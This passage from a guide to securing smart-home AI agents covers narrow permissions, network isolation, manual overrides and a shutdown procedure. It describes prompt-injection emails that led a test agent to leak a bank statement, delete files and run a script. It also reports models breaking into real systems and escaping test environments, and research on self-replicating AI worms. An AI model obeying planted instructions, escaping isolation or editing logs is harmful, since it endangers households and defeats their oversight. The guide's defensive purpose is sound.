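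The safest place for the unlock button is the lock's own app. The agent can provide a link to the app, as Gemini did in 2024, and the user presses "unlock" there, so the user never has to give the agent permission to move the bolt. A button in the agent's chat window is less safe, because an agent that can operate the same browser or phone might be able to press it.

A PIN also works as a limit on the agent if the user enters it only in the lock's app or on its keypad. If she types it into a chat or saves it in her notes, the agent may be able to supply it. Google's instructions for makers of connected devices have long offered two kinds of check, a plain "yes" and a PIN. A "yes" catches many misheard commands, but only the PIN does much to stop a visitor standing beside the smart speaker.

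An approval request should name the exact action, such as "Unlock the side door now?", because most people won't know what "allow Call action" means. Ordinary software should write the message from the command, since a hijacked model might describe unlocking the door as checking it. Each approval should cover one action and expire within about a minute.

A Home Assistant user could build this as a script that sends a fixed message to her phone and unlocks the side door only if she presses "approve" within 60 seconds. She would expose the script to the agent, but not the lock. A hijacked agent could still send the request when she is expecting a parcel, so she should look at who is outside before approving it. It might also repeat the request until she gives in, which she can prevent by limiting the script to a few runs a day.

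### One household, device by device

Suppose a family connects Claude to Home Assistant through the narrow address. Claude also reads one parent's email and calendar, so text from strangers can reach it. The family might set these permissions:

| Device | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | Switch and dim them | Mistakes are usually harmless and easy to reverse |
| Thermostat | Set it between 16 and 21°C | The limits prevent extreme settings |
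| Plug-in heater | Turn it off | Turning it on near clothes or bedding could start a fire |
| Oven | Turn it off and report whether it is on | The agent can't see what someone has left inside |
| Indoor camera | Nothing | Nobody can take back a picture once the agent has sent it elsewhere |
| Front door | Report whether it is closed | Unlocking it could let in an intruder |
| Garage | Report whether it is closed | Opening it exposes the contents and perhaps a door into the house |
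| Car | Manage charging | The car's charging scope doesn't include the doors |

The thermostat needs a script that corrects any number outside the limits before passing it on:

**Temperature set = min(21, max(16, temperature requested))**

A family could hide the thermostat from the agent and expose only a script that keeps the setting between 16 and 21 degrees. A request for 35 degrees would become 21, and a request for 5 would become 16. Many thermostats also have upper and lower limits in their own menus, which would apply whichever program sent the command. A home with a baby or a frail resident may need a higher minimum.

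A limit on each command isn't enough for the heater. If the agent could run it for an hour at a time, 48 commands would keep it on all weekend. A 2-kilowatt heater would use 96 kilowatt-hours in that time, which costs $28.80 at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The family could cap the daily total at two hours, but the agent still wouldn't detect a drying rack in front of the heater. Turning the heater off is useful and rarely dangerous, so the family allows the agent to do only that.

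Exposing the heater's smart plug would let the agent turn the heater on as well as off. The family should instead expose a script that can only turn it off, and do the same for the oven. Plugs need particular care because people move appliances between them, so a plug named "hall lamp" may later have a heater plugged into it.

Closing the garage makes the house more secure, but the door could come down on a bicycle or a pet if its safety sensor is faulty, and the agent can't be relied on to check first. Instead of letting the agent close the door, the family could have it send a reminder that the door is open.

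The manufacturer defines the car's charging permission, so other makes may not offer it. If the only permission available also lets the agent unlock the doors, the family can use the charger's own timer without connecting the car to the agent.

Home Assistant provides a plain-text snapshot of the devices exposed to a connected app. The family should read it before using the agent and check every exposed script, because a "goodnight" script that opens the garage would bypass the restriction in the table.

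### Separate accounts, expiry dates and revocation

These permissions don't help if the agent gets into the family's account with the lock maker through an emailed password reset. The family can reduce that risk by registering the lock, hub, camera and car under a separate email address that the agent can't read. If the new mailbox's own reset links go to the old address, though, the agent could use one to get into the new mailbox and then reset the device passwords. A separate address also won't stop an agent that can read login codes in text messages, or use a browser where someone is already signed in.

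The agent should have its own account on the hub, so that the family can cut it off without locking anyone else out and can tell its commands from theirs in the activity log. Automated Home's *Why giving AI total control over Home Assistant* recommends a dedicated account with few privileges and no access to locks, alarms or cameras. The article is a weak source, partly written with AI, but the first part of its advice is sensible. Home Assistant's narrow address accepts an account without administrator rights.

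A new account isn't enough for the second part. Home Assistant has traditionally let ordinary users operate every device, though they can't change system settings. A program with a long-lived token for such an account might still be able to unlock the door. The narrow address and the Expose list keep the lock out of its reach.

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten permission can do harm, but it doesn't prevent misuse before then. Where a service lets the owner choose the date, a few months is enough for a trial. Home Assistant's ten-year tokens last far too long for that, so the owner should set a calendar reminder to delete them.

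Reviewing the log can reveal commands at odd hours, new automations or attempts to use a device that the agent can't reach, though a burglary could happen before anyone reads it. The family should also check the lock's own app for new guest codes, because the hub may keep only a partial record of commands sent through the manufacturer's servers.

If something looks wrong, the family should revoke the agent's access on the hub first and then disconnect the hub in the agent's app. Disconnecting it only in the app may leave a working token behind. If the server uses a secret address as its key, they also need to change the address. They should then change any password the agent has seen.

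Revoking an agent's access doesn't undo what it has already set up. An automation it wrote will keep running, and a guest code it created may still open the door, so the family has to find and delete these separately. They can then test the revocation by asking the agent to turn on a lamp. If the lamp comes on, the agent still has another connection to the house.

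## Isolation, disconnection and manual control

Permissions limit what an agent can ask a hub or a manufacturer's servers to do, but not what else it can reach from the computer it runs on, such as family photos, a browser that is already signed in or a camera on the same Wi-Fi. Isolation limits that access. Each method of isolation blocks only certain routes, so an owner needs to know which route she wants to block.

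### What each barrier separates

| Barrier | What it keeps the agent away from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spare computer | Files and signed-in accounts on the main computer | The home network and every account the owner connects |
| Virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) | Files and signed-in accounts on the rest of the machine | Shared folders, usually the network, and every account the owner connects |
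| Sandbox | Files and internet addresses that its rules exclude | Whatever its rules allow |
| New accounts | The owner's own mail, documents and contacts | Anything the owner shares with the new accounts |
| Guest network | Devices on the main home network | Anything the agent can reach over the internet |
| Device with no internet connection | Control through the maker's servers | Control through a hub in the home |

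People often expect too much of a guest network. Suppose an agent runs on a spare laptop that uses the guest Wi-Fi, while the front-door lock uses the main Wi-Fi. The owner has linked the agent to her account with the lock's maker. When the agent unlocks the door, the command takes this route:

1. The laptop sends the command over the internet to the maker's servers.
2. The servers check the agent's access token.
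3. The servers pass the command to the lock over a connection that the lock opened earlier.
4. The lock draws back the bolt.

The laptop and the lock each connect to the internet, which the router is supposed to allow. They never contact each other directly, so the router has no traffic between their two networks to block. To keep the door locked, the owner has to restrict the account's access, for example by revoking the token.

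Now suppose that the owner never linked the agent to the lock, but the agent reads a hostile email with instructions to look for devices in the home. The agent can scan the network by trying each address (a typical home network has 254) and noting which ones respond. On the main network, it might find a camera that still has its factory password. Network segmentation can stop this kind of attack. If the agent is on the guest network, the router should discard its requests to the main network, so the scan should find nothing there.

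A guest network can also block connections the owner wants. If the Home Assistant hub is on the main network, an agent on the guest network can't reach it locally. Some routers let the owner make a single exception so the laptop can connect to the hub, and the hub's permissions then limit what the agent can do. If she gives the agent the hub's internet address instead, its commands will bypass the separation between the networks, just as they did with the lock.

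Many people sensibly put their smart devices on the guest network to keep them away from the family's computers, but an agent on the guest network would then share it with the locks and cameras. To keep the agent separate from both the computers and the smart devices, a household needs a third network. Muse and OpenAI's dots run in data centres, so a guest network makes no difference to them unless the owner connects the agent to the home network with a device such as the Muse Home Link.

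### How well Wi-Fi isolation works

Routers don't always enforce these barriers. *AirSnitch*, a study by Zhou, Pu and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, examined client isolation, a setting that should stop devices on the same Wi-Fi from contacting each other. No common standard defines it, so each manufacturer has built its own version. The researchers tested five recent home routers and two open-source programs that people can install on a router, and got around the isolation on all seven.

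The researchers also tried to cross from the guest network to the main one. On all five home routers, a device on the guest network could send traffic to a device on the main network, and on four it could also intercept that device's traffic. In one test, they took over a connection in about two seconds while the victim's computer was streaming a YouTube video, which continued without significant lag. The two open-source programs blocked the crossing when the researchers used the recommended guest settings.

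The attacker must already be on the Wi-Fi, perhaps as a visitor or through a hijacked device, which could be the computer that runs the agent. An attacker who reaches a lock may still be unable to open it, because the lock may reject commands without valid credentials. Intercepting encrypted traffic also doesn't reveal its contents. Zhou and colleagues ran the routers as access points behind a separate modem, and a router that manages the whole network might separate its guests better.

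The most practical defence in the study was to put the guest network on its own VLAN, a setting that makes one physical network behave like several. On a TP-Link access point, this stopped all the attacks, but few of the devices tested seemed to support VLANs without extra software. Buying a second access point may not help either, because the researchers also attacked devices across separate access points that shared the same wiring.

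Some manufacturers have released updates since the researchers contacted them. A guest network is still worth turning on, because it is free and may stop a simple scan. But an owner who uses one should still change her camera's factory password, because the guest network may not protect the camera.

### An agent on a Raspberry Pi

A spare computer limits what an attacker can take, as Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) demonstrates. Robert Triggs, a journalist, installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) with a fresh operating system, a throwaway Gmail account and some fake documents. Every five minutes, a scheduled task prompted the agent to summarise an unread email. The agent used Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Triggs could run on his gaming PC.

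Triggs then emailed the agent from an unfamiliar address and asked for bank details. The agent searched the documents folder, found a fake bank statement and sent it to him. In another email, he said he wanted to hide a birthday surprise from his wife, and the agent deleted the whole folder. A third email got it to download and run a script.

All three attacks worked, but the separate computer and account meant that the agent had only a fake statement to send and worthless files to delete.

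The isolation was incomplete, though. If the model ran on the gaming PC, the Raspberry Pi must have been connected to it, probably over the home network. Triggs notes that a more malicious script could have given an attacker access to the network. And if he had given the agent a token for his front door, an email might have caused the agent to unlock the door, even though the Raspberry Pi held nothing of value.

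The choice of model also mattered. GPT-4o mini was as compliant as Qwen3 about sending bank details and running commands, but GPT-5 nano always asked for confirmation first. Two of Google's Gemini Flash models refused to delete documents or run scripts without confirmation. Both did look for the financial documents, but Triggs reached a usage limit before he could see whether they would send them.

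Even an agent that asks first may already have sent a document's contents to the company that runs the model. Giving the agent only fake files avoids that problem, but then it isn't much use. Triggs doesn't report how often he repeated each test, and he used small, cheap models, so his results are weak evidence of how the strongest ones behave.

### What OpenClaw restricts by default

OpenClaw's settings restrict who can contact the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a regular installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. In most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message.

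These defaults would not have stopped Triggs. His agent fetched the hostile emails as part of the task he had given it, so the sender did not need a pairing code.

OpenClaw also comes as a container, a package that keeps a program apart from the rest of the computer. People may choose the container because it sounds safer, but it starts with less protection because it accepts connections from other machines by default. OpenClaw tells owners to add a login. The default setting may explain some of the exposed installations that Gen Threat Labs counted. Owners can check for risky settings with the command `openclaw security audit`.

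The sandbox is a separate setting that is off by default, according to OpenClaw Academy's *How to Secure Your OpenClaw Agent*, an unofficial guide. Turning it on restricts the agent's tools but not the gateway, the main program that receives messages and passes them to the agent. The guide may be out of date, so an owner should check this in her own version.

A shared home needs more separation. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Security* assumed one trusted user for each gateway. For people who don't trust each other, it recommended separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate computers. Housemates who share one agent therefore can't rely on it to keep their accounts apart.

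NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes how NemoClaw's sandbox intercepts requests to internet addresses that aren't on an approved list. The default list includes GitHub and the messaging app Telegram, so an attacker might still get data out through either. If the owner adds the lock maker's address, the sandbox will probably let an unlock command through as well.

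Even AI companies have got isolation wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI's agents also escaped from a test environment in July 2026. These were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so a household agent is much less likely to do the same. But it is easy to assume wrongly that a computer at home is offline. Anyone who builds an isolated set-up should test it from the agent's own computer, for example by trying to open a website and another device's settings page.

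### AI worms and old household devices

An agent can also attack a home where nobody installed it. Zhou and Freeman (2026), both of Anthropic, warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. One kind of AI worm would carry or download a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model on the devices it took over. There would be no central server to shut down. The worm might also work out how to use a device that its creator had never seen, which ordinary malware can't do.

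Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments, each of which tested a different part of the process:

| What the researchers tested | Model | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Nine types, including Macs, servers and small Nvidia boards | Worked on eight |
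| Running a model on cheap household devices | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 15 Android TV boxes, about $55 each | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Spreading across a network | GLM-5.2, running on a separate server | Eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud | Reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other |

In the spreading experiment, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each simulated device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for a TV box. It didn't have to break in, because the researchers had left open a debugging connection that required no login. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

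Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete this simplified cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the other openly available models in the test finished without help from GLM-5.2. The experiments therefore don't show that a model small enough for household devices can do the whole job.

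Palisade Research, a US research group, reported in May 2026 that AI models could break into computers, copy themselves and attack other machines from there. But its researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers (Euronews, 2026).

If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. That projection uses a general index of AI ability, so it may not hold for this task.

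The worm would also be slow. At 0.39 tokens a second, a reply of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, takes more than four minutes. Anthropic estimates that setting up a model at that speed would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. An ordinary worm can do its work within seconds of reaching a vulnerable device. Even so, if the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month.

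Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found the research unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report, he describes people who use AI to improve their attacks as the bigger threat at present. Critics in the White House and Silicon Valley, according to the report, accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to protect themselves from smaller rivals.

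The case for updating or retiring old devices holds whoever is right about AI worms, because criminals have already hijacked more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, into a network called Kimwolf. According to the Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV*, such devices are often insecure because some are cheaply made, some are for watching pirated television, and some come from companies that have since closed and can no longer fix them.

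A hijacked TV box endangers the rest of the home even if the household has never used an AI agent. The box is already inside the network, so an attacker can use it to look for a weak camera, hub or lock without getting past the router.

A household can reduce this risk in a few ways:

- Turn on automatic updates, starting with the router and the hub.
- Find out how long the maker will provide security updates. Since April 2024, makers have had to publish this for connected products sold to consumers in the UK.
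- Take an unsupported device off the Wi-Fi if it works without it, as most ovens do.
- Replace an unsupported device if it needs the internet and controls a door, a heater or a camera.
- Reset a device and remove it from its online account before selling it or giving it away.

An AI worm might also be easier to notice than an ordinary one. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists downloads of several gigabytes and unusual traffic between devices as possible signs. Some routers show how much data each device uses, so an owner could spot a TV box that downloads 20 gigabytes while everyone is asleep. Few people check these figures, and a software update or film can also cause a large download.

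### Keys, cut-outs and breakers

A manual override lets a person operate or stop a device without software. Cloud outages show which devices lack one. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which runs servers for many other companies, disrupted Ring cameras and Alexa speakers, and some people's Alexa alarms failed. Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress covers, which relied on the company's servers, were also affected. Some owners could not change the temperature, and one complained that his bed felt like a sauna. Eight Sleep then added Bluetooth control.

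In November 2021, a server fault stopped Tesla's app from connecting to many cars, and some owners who relied on their phones could not get in. Those who carried the key card could still unlock and drive their cars.

No AI agent caused either outage, but an owner who disconnects the house to stop a misbehaving agent may lose the same functions. She can check beforehand which ones would stop working by unplugging the router for ten minutes, putting her phone in flight mode, and trying the door, the lights, the heating and the garage. If the only front-door key is in a kitchen drawer, someone locked out can't reach it.

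Being able to operate a device by hand doesn't necessarily stop an agent from operating it too. A mechanical key lets the owner in when the lock's software fails, but it won't keep the agent from unlocking the door. A separate sliding bolt with no motor keeps the door shut even if the agent opens the main lock. People can usually fasten it only from inside, so it protects them while they sleep but not the house while they are out. A second lock that works only with a key covers both cases.

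Many portable heaters have a thermal cut-out, a switch that turns the heater off when it gets too hot. The cut-out works regardless of what command the heater has received, even if nobody is home. But it responds to the heater's own temperature, so clothes on a nearby drying rack might catch fire before it trips. An oven's cut-out has to allow normal cooking temperatures, so it won't protect a plastic tray left inside.

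An ordinary wall switch cuts the power to a smart bulb, and no command can turn the bulb on again until someone flips the switch back. Some smart switches only send a request to the hub, so they may do nothing when the hub has failed. The surest way to shut off a wired appliance such as an oven is to use its isolator switch or circuit breaker, but a breaker won't stop a battery-powered lock. Breakers need clear labels so that nobody has to guess in an emergency which one controls the oven.

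Most electric garage doors have a cord that disconnects the motor so that a person can move the door by hand. The cord normally hangs inside the garage, so if there is no other entrance, the owner needs a release that works from outside.

People who can't reach a breaker or turn a key need either a manual control they can operate, such as a large switch beside the bed, or someone nearby who has a key and knows what to turn off.

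### A shutdown order

If an agent starts doing something dangerous, the order of the steps matters. OpenClaw summarises its own procedure as "Contain, rotate, audit, and collect evidence", where "rotate" means replacing passwords and keys. For a household, that becomes:

1. **Cut the power or the network.** Turn off a dangerous appliance at the plug or the breaker, and lock any open door by hand. Then disconnect the computer that runs the agent.
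2. **Revoke the tokens.** Remove the agent's access on the hub and in the lock, car and email accounts.
3. **Change the passwords.** Start with the email account, because it receives the reset links for the others.
4. **Check the logs.** Look for commands, new users and settings that nobody in the house recognises.

If the owner changes passwords first, the agent can still act in the meantime, and some services keep existing tokens valid even after the change. The owner should make these changes from a phone or computer that the agent has never controlled, and choose "sign out of all devices" where a service offers it.

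Where the agent runs determines what she should disconnect:

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging the agent's own computer | An agent that runs on that computer | Automations already saved on the hub |
| Unplugging the router | Commands from the internet to devices on the home network | Commands to the car, and a cloud agent's use of email |
| Unplugging the hub | The hub's commands and automations | Commands through a maker's own servers |
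| Disconnecting the agent in its app | New commands from a cloud agent, if the app works properly | Tokens that the service hasn't revoked |

To stop Muse, for example, an owner could unplug the router to protect the devices at home and then use her phone's mobile data to disconnect Muse from her accounts. If Muse can also access her car, she should revoke that access straight away, because the car has its own mobile connection.

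She should save copies of the logs before she resets anything. The hub's and lock maker's records are more reliable than the agent's account of what it did, since an agent may be able to edit files on its computer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, also advises organisations to review any changes agents make to automated scripts. In a home, these scripts include the hub's automations.

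A clean log doesn't prove that nothing happened. When Anthropic searched its records after the July incidents, it missed a set of transcripts that recorded a fourth break-in, from January. It later searched about 481 million transcripts. A household has far fewer records to check, but some of its devices may keep none.

If the agent ran on a spare computer, the owner should erase the computer and reinstall everything instead of looking for individual problems. The agent may have left behind a background program or a hostile instruction in its memory, and she could easily miss either. She should also leave the agent's old memory files out of the new installation.
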